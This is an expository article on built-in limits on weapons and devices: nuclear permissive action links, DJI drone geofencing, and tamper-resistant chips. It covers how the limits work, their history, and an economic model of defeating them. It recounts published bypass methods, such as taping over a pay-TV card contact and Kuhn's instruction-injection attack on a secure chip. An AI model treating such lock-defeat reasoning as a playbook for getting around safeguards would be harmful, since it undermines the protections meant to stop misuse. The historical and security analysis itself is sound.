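# Permissive action links, geofencing and built-in limits on weapons and dual-use devices

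## What a built-in limit is, and whom it is meant to stop

Some weapons and civilian devices have built-in limits that prevent certain uses, even when the person holding them wants to override those limits. Most American nuclear weapons have a coded lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. For about a decade, drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI would not take off beside an airport runway. The drones compared their GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, a technique called geofencing (Fortune, 2015).

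Permissive action links and geofencing are built-in limits, which are restrictions that a designer builds into a device or program so that it blocks certain uses or cannot perform them. Some GPS receivers, engines, guns and graphics cards also have built-in limits, and AI companies now train similar restrictions into their models.

American weapons designers wanted a lock that would stop a foreign government from using a stolen bomb, even if it had the bomb's drawings and a staff of weapons scientists. DJI mostly wanted its drone geofencing to make hobbyists notice that they were near a runway.

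### Maker, holder and key-holder

Three roles matter for any such limit. The maker designs the device and its limit. The holder, who may be the owner or a thief, has the device and can work on it undisturbed. The key-holder can lift the limit in a way the design provides, such as a code, a signature or a server setting.

For an American nuclear weapon, the designer, the holder and the person who can authorise its use are separate. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's official handbook, the National Nuclear Security Administration designs and builds the weapon, the Defense Department has custody of it for most of its life, and only the President can authorise its use. British missile submarines combine two of these roles. According to the security engineer Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), the boat's officers keep the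 arming material in safes on board, beside a letter from the Prime Minister about when to use the missiles. The British government worried that under the American arrangement a commander might be left with missiles that nobody alive could unlock. The British limit therefore depends entirely on the officers' restraint.

The number of parties also depends on who is counting. An American bomber crew sees the President, who has the code, as a separate party. A government in Moscow or Beijing sees the agency that built the bomb, the military that stores it and the President who can release it as one party, the United States. A PAL gives that government some protection against a rogue American colonel, but none if the United States decides to use the bomb.

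Of the three roles, the holder's most affects how hard the maker's job is. In *Tamper Resistance*, a survey of attacks on supposedly secure chips, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) say the most important question is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Their example of a device protected by supervision is the Visa security module, a small safe with a computer inside that banks used to check customers' PINs. A service engineer could disable its tamper circuits on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks accepted this weakness because the module was in a computer room where staff watched it and controlled service visits. A pay-TV company can't supervise its cards this way because they are in subscribers' homes, and a pirate can buy dozens to practise on.

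### Accidents and adversaries

A nuclear bomb has safety devices to guard against accidents and security devices to guard against deliberate misuse. The two kinds can look alike.

For safety, the Department of Defense requires that, before a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. Designers meet those limits partly with a stronglink, a switch that responds only to one particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. They pair it with a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that is designed to fail under heat or impact before the stronglink does. The pulse pattern resembles a secret code, but American designers have generally left it unclassified because it only has to differ from anything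 that lightning or a shorted wire might produce by chance.

Those odds apply to random events such as lightning strikes, not to a thief who knows the pattern and sends it deliberately. American weapons engineers therefore treat protection against deliberate misuse as a separate category, called use control, which includes PALs. Its stated aim in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) is to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, which is more modest than one in a billion. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001), a history of one of the weapons laboratories, treats safety, security and use control as distinct disciplines. In this usage, "security" mostly means guards, barriers and vetted staff, though engineers outside the weapons field also call the lock a security device.

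DJI's geofence was closer to a safety device than a security device, at least by the company's account. An older DJI FAQ describes its main function as informing pilots and helping to prevent unintended flights, with newcomers and recreational users in mind. In January 2025, just after replacing its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings, DJI argued in *Get The Facts* that the system had always been a tool for education and never for enforcement. DJI had good reason to say this after removing the restriction, but the FAQ had made much the same point while the restriction was in force. However, according to DJI's *Airport GEO Zones*, the company also drew zones around prisons and nuclear power plants, where careless hobbyists are hardly the main worry. A system meant to prevent unintended flights was poorly suited to keeping a determined pilot away from those sites.

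### Picking and bypassing

An attacker can defeat a lock by picking it or bypassing it. Picking means finding the code or another input that the lock accepts. Bypassing means going around the lock to get the forbidden use without the code.

Picking is easier to analyze than bypassing. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, and trying one every second would exhaust them in under twelve days. The maker can defend against this with a longer code, or with a counter that shuts the device down after a few wrong guesses. The risk of bypassing can't be calculated this way, because the maker has to think of every route that does not go through the lock.

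A bypass can be as crude as a piece of tape. Anderson and Kuhn recount that early pay-TV cards started with every channel enabled, and the broadcaster then sent signals to switch off the channels a subscriber had not paid for. The card needed a higher voltage through one metal contact to record that change, so subscribers who taped over the contact kept every channel without learning any keys, even after they cancelled their subscriptions.

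A more sophisticated case is Kuhn's attack on the DS5002FP, a chip that a European signals security agency had described as the most secure processor on general sale. The chip stored its program encrypted in external memory and decrypted each instruction as it fetched it. Kuhn fed it made-up encrypted instructions, more than 300 a second, and watched for any with a recognisable effect. Each hit revealed how the chip decrypted one more location. Kuhn could soon write valid encrypted instructions, and used them to make the chip send out its entire memory. Kuhn did not open the chip or exploit a weakness in the cipher. The attack took less than three months in a student laboratory, with an ordinary PC and about $300 of other equipment.

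Designers of nuclear locks aimed to prevent bypassing. A passage quoted in Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* states the belief that someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still could not detonate it without the code. Few makers of anything else have aimed so high. A senior official at a government agency told Anderson and Kuhn that nobody can keep the contents of a chip from a capable, motivated opponent, and that a maker can at most "impose cost and delay".

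### Four ways a limit ends

Defeat by the holder, through picking or bypassing, is only one of the ways in which a limit can end.

The holder can also leave the limit intact and get an unrestricted substitute. Anderson and Kuhn credit nuclear controls with having prevented rogue governments from stealing atomic weapons "(as opposed to making)" them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after its 1994 agreement with Washington collapsed in 2003, and developed its own bombs, which no lock on an American weapon could have prevented.

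The key-holder can also lift the limit. The lock has worked as designed, but the forbidden use is now possible. Whether that counts as a failure depends on who was relying on the lock. The system is meant to let a president who orders a strike unlock the weapon, but a country that found the lock reassuring can no longer rely on it.

Finally, the maker can remove the limit altogether. On 17 November 2025 DJI (2025) announced that it would turn all its remaining no-fly zones worldwide into warning zones and retire the service pilots had used to apply for permission to fly in them. DJI justified the change by saying that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and that aviation law still applied to anyone who flew.

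A limit has held up if none of these four things happened while someone wanted the forbidden use. A lock's spotless record is no evidence that it works if nobody wanted to misuse what it protects.

### What it costs to defeat one

If a maker can only impose cost and delay, it helps to know how much cost. Let F be the one-off cost of finding a method that works, N the number of devices it works on, and m the cost of applying it each time. Defeating the limit on all N devices costs F + N × m, so the cost per device is

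F/N + m.

Suppose a team spends $1 million finding a way around a lock, and applying the method takes $20 of parts and labour per device. If the method works on 100,000 identical devices, the research comes to $10 a device and the total to $30. If it works on only one device, because the maker built every unit differently, the same attack costs $1,000,020.

Security researchers have repeatedly reasoned this way. In *Class Breaks*, Schneier uses the title phrase for a flaw that opens a whole class of systems. One clever person finds the attack and then writes software that repeats it. In the formal model in *Strategic Remote Attestation* (2021), attackers pay to develop an exploit only once for each class of device, however many devices of that class they attack. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's called the problem in copy protection "Break-Once, Run Everywhere".

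The average doesn't show that people who benefit from an attack need not share the cost of developing it. Schneier points out that if the inventor of an attack on a door lock publishes the software, anyone can open every lock of that type. F is then zero for everyone else, and they pay only m. Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), an assessment of anti-piracy schemes for film discs, warns that an attacker with no profit motive is likely to give the details away. Kuhn's three months of work on the DS5002FP, for example, were academic research. A maker who reasons that no customer would spend $1 million to save a few hundred dollars therefore overlooks people who would develop an attack for other reasons.

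A maker can respond by reducing N. One scheme that Independent Security Evaluators assessed put separate protective code on each film, so an attacker who had cracked one title had to start again on the next. Its designers wanted to delay piracy through the first few weeks after release, when it does the most financial damage, and did not expect to stop it for good.

A maker can also design a device so that a failed attempt destroys it. Suppose, in the invented example, that only one attempt in four succeeds and each failure ruins a device worth $2,000. Attacking all 100,000 devices then yields 25,000 working ones. Each working device costs $40 in research, $80 for four rounds of parts and labour, and $6,000 for three ruined devices. The total is $6,120, roughly two hundred times the original $30.

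Money is no longer a good measure when the holder has only one device. The holder spends about a million dollars on a one-in-four chance of success, and a failure leaves no device for another attempt. The holder also has no spares to practice on. Anderson and Kuhn report that a Cambridge team reverse-engineered Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and that such work usually used up about six copies of a chip, which is a cheap loss when the chips are processors.

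Self-destruction is a much better defence against someone who has stolen one bomb than against someone who has stolen several. Anderson notes in *Nuclear Command and Control* that American designers assume a renegade state would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. If, for illustration, each attempt has a one in four chance of success, a thief with four bombs has about a 68 per cent chance of getting at least one to work, even if the failures teach the thief nothing.

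F can also change. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a similar formula for criminal hacking: profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the one-off cost of finding the flaw and building the attack. They observe that software with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to break than software with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have tended to leave obscure products alone. They argue that language models reduce the one-off cost and so remove that protection. The same would apply to any built-in limit that has survived mainly because too few people owned the device to make breaking it worthwhile.

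A high F/N + m does not stop a holder who has a cheaper option. Someone who can buy an unrestricted substitute for $25 will not spend $30 on breaking a lock. The formula also leaves out the key-holder and the maker, either of whom can cut the holder's cost to nearly zero in a day. After DJI turned its no-fly zones into warning zones, users could get past one by tapping "Confirm".

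## Coded locks inside nuclear weapons: how they work

To unlock a PAL, a crew enters a number on a controller outside the weapon. The controller sends the number down a cable to a decoder deep inside. The decoder closes a switch, completing the circuits that arm the weapon, only if the number is right.

Unlocking a weapon does not set it off. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, American designers settled on three conditions for a detonation: "authorization, environment, intent". The PAL code supplies the authorisation. The weapon must also sense the right physical surroundings, and the officer in command must unambiguously order its use.

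The President's card holds authorisation codes, which show that an order is genuine, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin explained in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004). The President does not carry the PAL codes that open the lock. Air force bases keep those codes in encrypted form.

### A safety switch with a second use

The coded lock developed from a safety device. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories were adding environmental sensing devices to warheads. Such a device keeps part of the arming circuit open until the weapon has moved as it would in a real attack. A missile warhead has to undergo weightlessness, and an artillery shell has to undergo an acceleration thousands of times that of gravity. Falling off a lorry doesn't produce either condition.

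Atomic demolition munitions were a problem because soldiers carried them to the target and set them off with a timer, so no distinctive motion came before the explosion. Stevens recounts that Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a small electromechanical switch that could solve this. The switch closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon, so the pulses acted as an artificial environment. Stevens calls the series "a code, but not in a cryptographic sense".

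Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory, heard about the switch at a routine briefing in 1960. That December he went to Europe as scientific adviser to a congressional committee that was worried about who really had custody of American weapons there. He came back with the idea that a coded switch could also control who used a weapon.

Agnew's group described a first design in a January 1961 memo. Bellovin obtained a copy and has published the main passage. The device had a connector that a crew could reach easily, for example near an access door, and a cable running from it to a decoder "in a relatively inaccessible location". The code could be reset. Until the decoder received the code, its output switch would interrupt the circuits that charge the weapon's firing unit, which stores the electrical energy for the detonators.

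A lock at that point had to interrupt only the electrical supply shared by all the detonators. A lock on the detonator wires would have needed a switch for each one, and some bombs of the period had dozens of detonators, 92 in one model. Breaking the circuit at the shared supply also meant that a locked weapon never held an electrical charge, which made it safer to store and handle.

The decoder had to be hard to reach because anyone willing to open the casing could wire around a lock on the surface. With the decoder deep inside, a thief would have to take the bomb apart and put it back together in working order. Designers also put false markings on some early switches to mislead anyone who lacked the manual. Bellovin concludes that bypassing the early PALs was difficult but possible.

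### From combination locks to category F

The government could not quickly fit the new switch to some weapons, so it gave them ordinary mechanical combination locks as a stopgap. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the plan in a paper attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). On certain bombs, the lock would cover a socket that needed a plug before the bomb could arm. Crews would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and 8-inch artillery shells, in safes built to destroy their contents. Wiesner proposed no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear missile so small that any lock would be awkward.

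Some later combination locks let two people hold half the combination each. Either person could still have found the other half alone in well under an hour, because the two missing digits of a four-digit combination leave only 100 possibilities and these locks did not limit the number of tries.

The electrical locks came in lettered categories. Published lists go straight from D to F.

| Type | Code length | Limit on wrong codes | Main features |
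|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | 3 to 5 digits | None | Blocks a socket, a cavity or a control panel |
| Category A | 4 digits | None | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugs in a portable controller |
| Category B | 4 digits | Later models only | For bombs; works from the cockpit; crews can check, relock and rekey it |
| Category C | 6 digits | Yes | Longer code |
| Category D | 6 digits | Yes | Accepts several codes, including training and disabling codes |
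| Category F | 12 digits | Yes | Longer code; at least partly electronic |

The cockpit connection in category B let a bomber take off with its bombs still locked and receive the code in the air. Not every aircraft had this connection. Crews of the B-1 bomber had to unlock the PALs before take-off, according to *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005). A second coded switch then kept them from releasing the bombs until they received another code. The Department of Defense treats that switch as part of the aircraft's weapon system and the PAL as part of the warhead.

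*Nuclear Command and Control* explains that when technicians exposed a lock, for instance to replace its power supply, they might learn its code. If every weapon had the same code, one careless or disloyal technician could compromise them all, but if each had its own, the President would have to send thousands of codes in the middle of a war. Small batches of weapons therefore shared a code, and rekeying let custodians replace a code that had leaked.

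In the 1960s and 1970s the United States moved away from plans for a single massive strike, so the President needed to be able to release one set of weapons, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany, while the rest stayed locked. A category D lock could hold six 6-digit codes, any of which would unlock it. One weapon could therefore belong to several groups, and sending a single code could release a whole group.

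Someone had to derive the codes for thousands of weapons from one presidential order. The derivation had to be one-way, so that a technician who was given one bomb's code in order to change its battery could not use it to work out the code that unlocks all the weapons.

Training codes let crews rehearse the procedure by making a weapon behave as if it were armed while it stays locked. Other codes disable the weapon, and Elliott reports that categories D and F can do this violently and by remote control. Such a command is useful to soldiers whose position is about to be overrun. The disabling methods are secret, and published accounts of them are speculation.

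By 2005, the American bombs and cruise missiles that Elliott lists had locks from the two newest categories. The B61 models for fighter-bombers had the 12-digit lock, and the bombs for the B-2 had the 6-digit category D lock. Elliott could not establish what kind of coded lock, if any, was on the warheads of land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

### What a limit on tries buys

Suppose a lock has one code, chosen at random from M possibilities, and allows k different guesses. The chance of opening it by guessing is

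k/M.

An early 4-digit lock had 10,000 possible codes and no limit on tries, so a thief with enough time was certain to open it. Trying every code at ten seconds each would take just under 28 hours, and finding the right one would take half that on average. Elliott notes that relying on such a lock meant assuming the weapon would stay in fairly safe hands. A rogue officer on a guarded base was unlikely to get a day alone with the keypad, but someone who had stolen the bomb would have that much time.

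If a lock allowed ten guesses (an invented figure, since the real limits are secret), a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a 6-digit code and a 1 in 100 billion chance of guessing a 12-digit code. If the 6-digit lock held six valid codes, as a category D lock could, the chance would rise to about 6 in 100,000.

The limit on guesses matters even for a 12-digit code. Trying every code by hand, at ten seconds a guess, would take more than 300,000 years, but a machine that could enter a million codes a second would finish in under twelve days if the lock accepted them at that rate. If the lock allows only ten guesses, the machine is no more likely to find the code than a person entering guesses by hand.

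Group codes weaken this protection. A thief who captured 100 weapons with the same 6-digit code could try ten different numbers on each, making 1,000 guesses in all. The chance of finding the code would be 1 in 1,000, though ten wrong guesses would disable a weapon. With a 12-digit code, the chance would be 1 in a billion.

All of these figures hold only if the code is random and secret, which was reportedly not the case for the Strategic Air Command's Minuteman missiles. The White House paper also pointed out that commanders could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would make the weapon as ready to use as it was before it had a lock.

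### The protective skin

These calculations don't apply to a thief who bypasses the lock. Wiesner's paper listed four possible purposes for a PAL, in order of technical difficulty. The easiest was to stop a single deranged person. The second was to meet the legal and political requirements for American control, and the third was to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle. The hardest was to make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

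Wiesner told Kennedy that the available locks would probably stop individuals and would deter troops. Fully protecting a seized weapon would require a mechanism that made the weapon destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock, and Wiesner recommended research on one.

Scientists at the Livermore laboratory had started working in 1961 on how to protect PALs from tampering. According to *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987), the scientists gave up on building an indestructible lock and tried instead to build a weapon that would become unusable if someone interfered with its PAL. By 1964 they had shown that the approach worked.

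According to Stevens, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the weapons programme, moved the work from Livermore to Sandia in mid-1963. The engineers had finished the technology two years later, but no weapon was due to receive it, so they shelved it. A protective system of this kind eventually went into weapons with category D and F locks.

The system generally wraps the weapon or its lock in a skin that senses intrusion. If someone pierces the skin, the system damages parts that the weapon needs in order to explode. The Department of Defense calls this active protection and distinguishes it from command disablement, which a legitimate user triggers on purpose. Entering too many wrong codes can also disable the weapon. In either case, only the factory can repair it.

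A protective skin is easier to engineer than an unbreakable lock. It only has to detect an attack and act before the attacker can stop it, while the lock would have to withstand every possible tool for an unlimited time. An implosion bomb must fire its explosives with a precision on the order of hundreds of nanoseconds, so the protective system can prevent a nuclear explosion without destroying much.

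The skin also adds another way for the weapon to fail. A skin that reacted to rough handling or routine maintenance as if it were an attack would disable the owner's weapon. Elliott points out that every such device adds a small risk of failure, and the American military worried that locks would make its weapons less reliable.

The strongest public claim for the protective system is that even a thief with drawings and a national laboratory's skills could not detonate the weapon without the code. Stein and Feaver reported this in 1987 as the belief at the time about weapons with category D and F locks. They did not extend the claim to the older locks, many of which were still in service.

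Officials have usually claimed less for PALs than Stein and Feaver did. Admiral Gerald Miller told a congressional subcommittee in 1976 that the purpose of PALs was "to reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation". The Department of Defense manual of 1996, issued when categories D and F were already in use, says PALs can "delay" such a detonation. Because the manual covers all PALs, it does not directly contradict Stein and Feaver's claim about the best ones, but it does not repeat that claim either. Their claim also concerns only detonating the weapon as built. Even if they were right, a state that stole one would still have its plutonium or uranium.

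### Strong links and other protection against accidents

Descriptions of PALs often include strong links, weak links, unique signals and environmental sensors, because these can hold open the same arming circuits as a PAL. Unlike PALs, they are mainly meant to prevent accidents.

In a modern American weapon, the parts that fire the detonators sit inside a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Strong links are the gates in that barrier. Elliott describes the usual arrangement as two strong links in series. The first opens on a signal from outside the weapon that represents human intent. The second opens on a signal that represents the right flight path, and that signal can reach it only through the first.

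Designers count on each link to keep its gate shut in all but about one accident in a thousand. If the two links fail independently, the chance that both gates open in an accident is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is the requirement. Because this figure depends on independence, designers build the two links differently, so that whatever breaks one is less likely to break the other.

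Weak links are a safeguard in case the barrier fails. A common example is a capacitor in the firing circuit, which a fire would destroy.

The unique signal is the unclassified pulse pattern that opens a strong link. It generally consists of 24 events, each of one of two kinds, which allows about 16.8 million patterns, nearly seventeen times the number of 6-digit PAL codes. On many designs, a single wrong event locks the link. The signal should therefore be harder to guess than a PAL code, but the pattern is always the same for a given type of link, so someone who knows it does not need to guess.

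The PAL code and the unique signal also need different input devices. Bellovin reports that safety engineers judged keyboards unsuitable for the unique signal, because people make mistakes typing a long pattern and a shorter entry would not be distinctive enough. A crew can type a PAL code because its digits only need to be secret.

Environmental sensors fall between the two groups. They are meant to prevent accidents, but they also hinder a thief, who would have to launch the warhead or drop the bomb in roughly the intended way. Elliott argues that strong links also provide some control. That is true against an ignorant thief, but not against the opponent Stein and Feaver had in mind, who has drawings and a laboratory.

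Sandia insisted on keeping safety and use control apart, with separate hardware and separate teams. One reason, according to Stevens, is timing. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way, but a use-control switch should close soon after the order arrives so that the crew is ready to act. One switch doing both jobs would have to compromise on one of them.

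An episode with the B61-5 bomb shows how separate the PAL was from the bomb's safety features. The bomb went on alert in Europe under F-4 fighters that were too old to send the unique signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal on the ground when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link during loading. This left the bomb on alert without one of its two safety features, but it did not unlock the PAL.

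### Documents, guesses and tests

Good evidence supports the broad outline of the PAL. The 1961 memo gives the first design, the White House paper gives the purposes, and declassified government papers list several of the categories with their code lengths. The sources disagree on details. Some give the category A code five digits instead of four. *Nuclear Command and Control* places the early lock inside the plutonium core, whereas Agnew's group wrote about interrupting the arming circuits. Elliott's description of the categories draws on Bellovin's research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

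Accounts of how the later locks work inside are mostly guesswork. In a 2004 talk, Bellovin offered two hypotheses. The first is that early PALs used rotors, like those in wartime cipher machines, to break the high-voltage path to the detonators, and that newer ones use switches controlled by a microprocessor. The second is that the weapon stores its firing instructions in encrypted form, and they cannot be decrypted without the code. Bellovin found no published evidence for encrypted timing, and ended the talk by admitting, "I still don't know anything definite on how PALs work".

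The 1961 memo confirms that the lock broke an electrical path, as the first guess held, but at an earlier point than Bellovin had supposed. Bellovin has since agreed that the real arrangement makes more sense. Nothing comparable is public for category F. Elliott infers from the microcontrollers in recent weapons that they may use cryptography, which is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. Anderson writes that American systems now use public-key cryptography to derive codes in one direction only. Bellovin had found no sign of it inside the locks, whose codes are too short for any known public-key method. They could both be right if the cryptography is in the equipment that manages the codes.

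There is even less evidence of how well the locks resist attack. Stevens defines use control as the probability that an adversary who has the weapon can produce a nuclear explosion, but says nobody can meaningfully quantify it because it depends on who the adversary is. Sandia's engineers faced this problem in 1963, when they had no performance specification to design or test against because nobody had defined the threat.

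So they had people attack the designs, a practice they called blackhatting. Sandia formed an internal team and hired two outside contractors, the Stanford Research Institute and a small local firm, for work that ran from July 1963 to November 1965. Stevens does not give the contractors' results.

Stevens reports that Sandia sent a prototype of the first switch to the National Security Agency, the government's codebreakers, who spent about two weeks trying to pick it and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, was not satisfied and later found a way to pick it. Stevens concludes that deep knowledge of small electromechanical switches may have mattered more than independence from the designers.

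That makes the codebreakers' failure poor evidence that the switch was secure, and it is a reason for caution about any lock known to have been examined only by outsiders who had two weeks. It also shows that the laboratories looked for weaknesses and sometimes found them before an enemy could. For the locks now in service, neither outside test results nor the laboratories' own findings are public, and no adversary is publicly known to have tried to defeat one.

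## How the nuclear locks were adopted, delayed and set to zero

Before nuclear weapons had locks, whoever had one could set it off, so American presidents controlled the weapons by deciding who could have them. As Knight-Boyle recounts in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), Harry Truman refused in 1948 to hand the bombs to the military because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept them instead.

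This arrangement ended in the 1950s. Commanders wanted weapons beside the aircraft and missiles that would carry them, and by early 1959 President Eisenhower had given the Department of Defense custody of all the weapons at forward sites. The weapons had changed too. Early bombs had a separate capsule of nuclear material that a custodian could keep in a safe, but newer bombs left the factory with the material sealed inside.

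### American bombs on allied aircraft

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States agreed to keep nuclear warheads in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. The allies would supply aircraft, missiles and crews. American law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons, so American custodians would hold the warheads until the President released them. The military interpreted "custody" as enough control that nobody could get a weapon without permission except by force.

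This was workable for slower weapons. The custodian of an Honest John, a short-range missile, kept the arming plug and would insert it only after receiving a genuine order. But aircraft on quick alert had to be ready to take off within fifteen minutes. By early 1960 NATO's supreme commander, an American general, had allowed some allied squadrons to keep two aircraft each on this alert with complete American bombs attached.

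Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy doubted that it was legal to arm allied aircraft with American bombs. Senator Clinton Anderson thought the United States lost sole custody of a bomb once it was loaded on an allied aircraft. Representative Chet Holifield thought it lost custody when the aircraft took off. The Defense and State Departments disagreed with both.

In November and December 1960, Holifield and four colleagues visited more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, with Harold Agnew of Los Alamos as an adviser. In the best-known account of the trip, they found alert aircraft in Germany and Turkey carrying usable nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry at the German airfield what would happen if the pilot suddenly decided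 to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew advised him to shoot the bomb instead.

Holifield, writing to President Kennedy for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), called the custody system "fictional". The following year he told General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a closed session that the United States had, for all practical purposes, turned custody over to friendly nations and kept only a "token", according to the transcript (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He worried about unstable governments, Communist infiltration and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers seized the weapons.

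Such a revolt seemed plausible in 1962. Gunmen had just put seven bullets through President de Gaulle's car, and Holifield wondered who would take over France if the next attempt succeeded. During an earlier revolt by generals, the French government had reportedly ordered a nuclear device in Algeria detonated to keep it out of the army's hands.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy took up the problem within weeks of taking office. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to allied forces until plans for locks were under way. The *NSAM List*, an index of presidential national security orders, has an entry for 6 April 1961 on protecting NATO's weapons against unauthorised use.

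In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, the science adviser, gave Kennedy five options, each covering more weapons than the one before. The White House paper includes an estimated completion date for each.

| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy; bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert | June 1963 |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British forces based in Britain | October 1963 |
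| 3 | Option 2, plus weapons for British forces based in Britain | December 1963 |
| 4 | Option 3, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 |
| 5 | Option 4, plus weapons for American forces in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 |

Weapons that allies could fire at short notice came first. Weapons for American forces did not appear until option 4.

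Kennedy chose option 5. National Security Action Memorandum 160, dated 6 June 1962, committed the government to putting locks on all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, American as well as allied. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce them.

Holifield's committee had started the push for locks, and its report had recommended them on all weapons in NATO Europe, but it now thought Kennedy was going too far. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee saw no need for locks on American ships, where no foreigner could reach the weapons and a lock might only cause delay.

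The two sides also disagreed about whether to treat every NATO force alike. When Washington decided not to give two-stage weapons to allied alert squadrons, it also withdrew them from American alert squadrons. Holifield objected to such uniformity and wanted the government to judge each ally individually. The administration had a diplomatic reason for caution, because putting locks only on allied weapons would have openly shown distrust of the allies. Kennedy's order instructed the Secretary of Defense to consult the State Department about the political problems of having separate American and allied weapons.

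### What the military feared and what it gained

General Lemnitzer accepted that locks were useful where foreign troops might get hold of a weapon. But he feared that American troops would need their weapons and be unable to use them because a nuclear explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. He told the committee that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device "that is hurried through".

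This fear was reasonable, because the committee had found that the Americans at one base relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. If the line were cut, a commander without orders could still fire unlocked weapons but not locked ones. Giving the combination to the custodian in the field, as Wiesner's paper allowed, would have removed most of the lock's protection.

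The military came to accept the locks because they also solved a military problem. Weapons in a few storage sites are easy to guard, but an enemy who knows where the sites are can destroy or capture many at once. Spreading the weapons out in a crisis makes them harder to hit, but it also puts them in the hands of more people, with less supervision. With a lock on each weapon, headquarters could spread them out and still decide whether anyone used them. Kennedy's freeze gave commanders another reason to cooperate, since allied units would get no more weapons until the locks were on their way.

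The Cuban missile crisis came four months after Kennedy's order. Some weapons had locks by then, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which were at the top of Wiesner's list, did not. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the President's permission.

### Twelve years late

Wiesner had estimated that the whole programme would be complete by August 1964. In 1974 an armed quarrel broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. The American Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs, and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of them. This was very close to what Holifield had feared in 1960. The details call for some caution because they come from a memoir that Thomas Reed, a later Secretary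 of the Air Force, published thirty years afterwards.

Fitting the remaining locks took until about 1976. The job had grown in the meantime, as the number of American nuclear weapons in Europe rose to a peak of more than 7,000 in 1971, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023).

Many of the locks were also poor. According to Stein and Feaver, about half of the American weapons in Europe in 1981 still had mechanical combination locks, a stopgap from 1962.

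There is no public report of an ally seizing an American weapon in these years. The locks can't have done much to prevent it, because many weapons had a weak lock or none. Guards, custodians and the allies' interest in keeping American protection must have mattered most.

### Eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, described the best-known failure of a nuclear lock in 2004. He alleged that the code for unlocking America's Minuteman missiles had been 00000000 until 1977.

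Kennedy's order covered only weapons in NATO commands, so it did not apply to the Minuteman nuclear missiles that the Air Force keeps in silos in the United States. Blair accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of the order.

The code was for a panel in the underground launch centre, not for a PAL inside the warhead. A Minuteman would not accept a launch command until the crew had "enabled" it with a coded signal, after which they could turn their keys to launch it. The panel had eight small wheels, and the crew could set each one to a digit. Blair's allegation is therefore no evidence about the codes for bombs in Europe, although Kristensen and colleagues describe it as if it were about PALs in general.

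Blair (2015) quotes three official documents in support. The first is the Minuteman technical manual as of June 1973. It has a picture of the panel with every wheel at zero and a statement that "under normal conditions" the wheels will be in that position. Its launch checklist has a step for turning the panel's switch to ENABLE, but none for entering a code. Blair adds from experience that the wheels stayed at zero throughout the launch procedure, and writes that thousands of other former crew members could confirm this.

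The March 1978 manual describes a different panel, which takes twelve characters instead of eight and is normally set to P7P7P7P7P7P7. A new checklist step, 16A, requires a crew member to insert an unlock code before turning the switch. According to Blair, no earlier manual in the series, which goes back to 1962, mentions unlock codes.

The 1977 history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, explains the change. A programme called Rivet Save would allow one of the two crew members to sleep on duty. Blair writes that the command wanted to save money by cutting the number of crews, and offered the naps as relief for those who remained. But a sleeping officer could not watch a colleague, as the Air Force's two-man rule required. To compensate, the command planned to remove the enabling code from the launch centre and install a new panel. The crew would then receive the code from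 outside, in the message ordering the launch.

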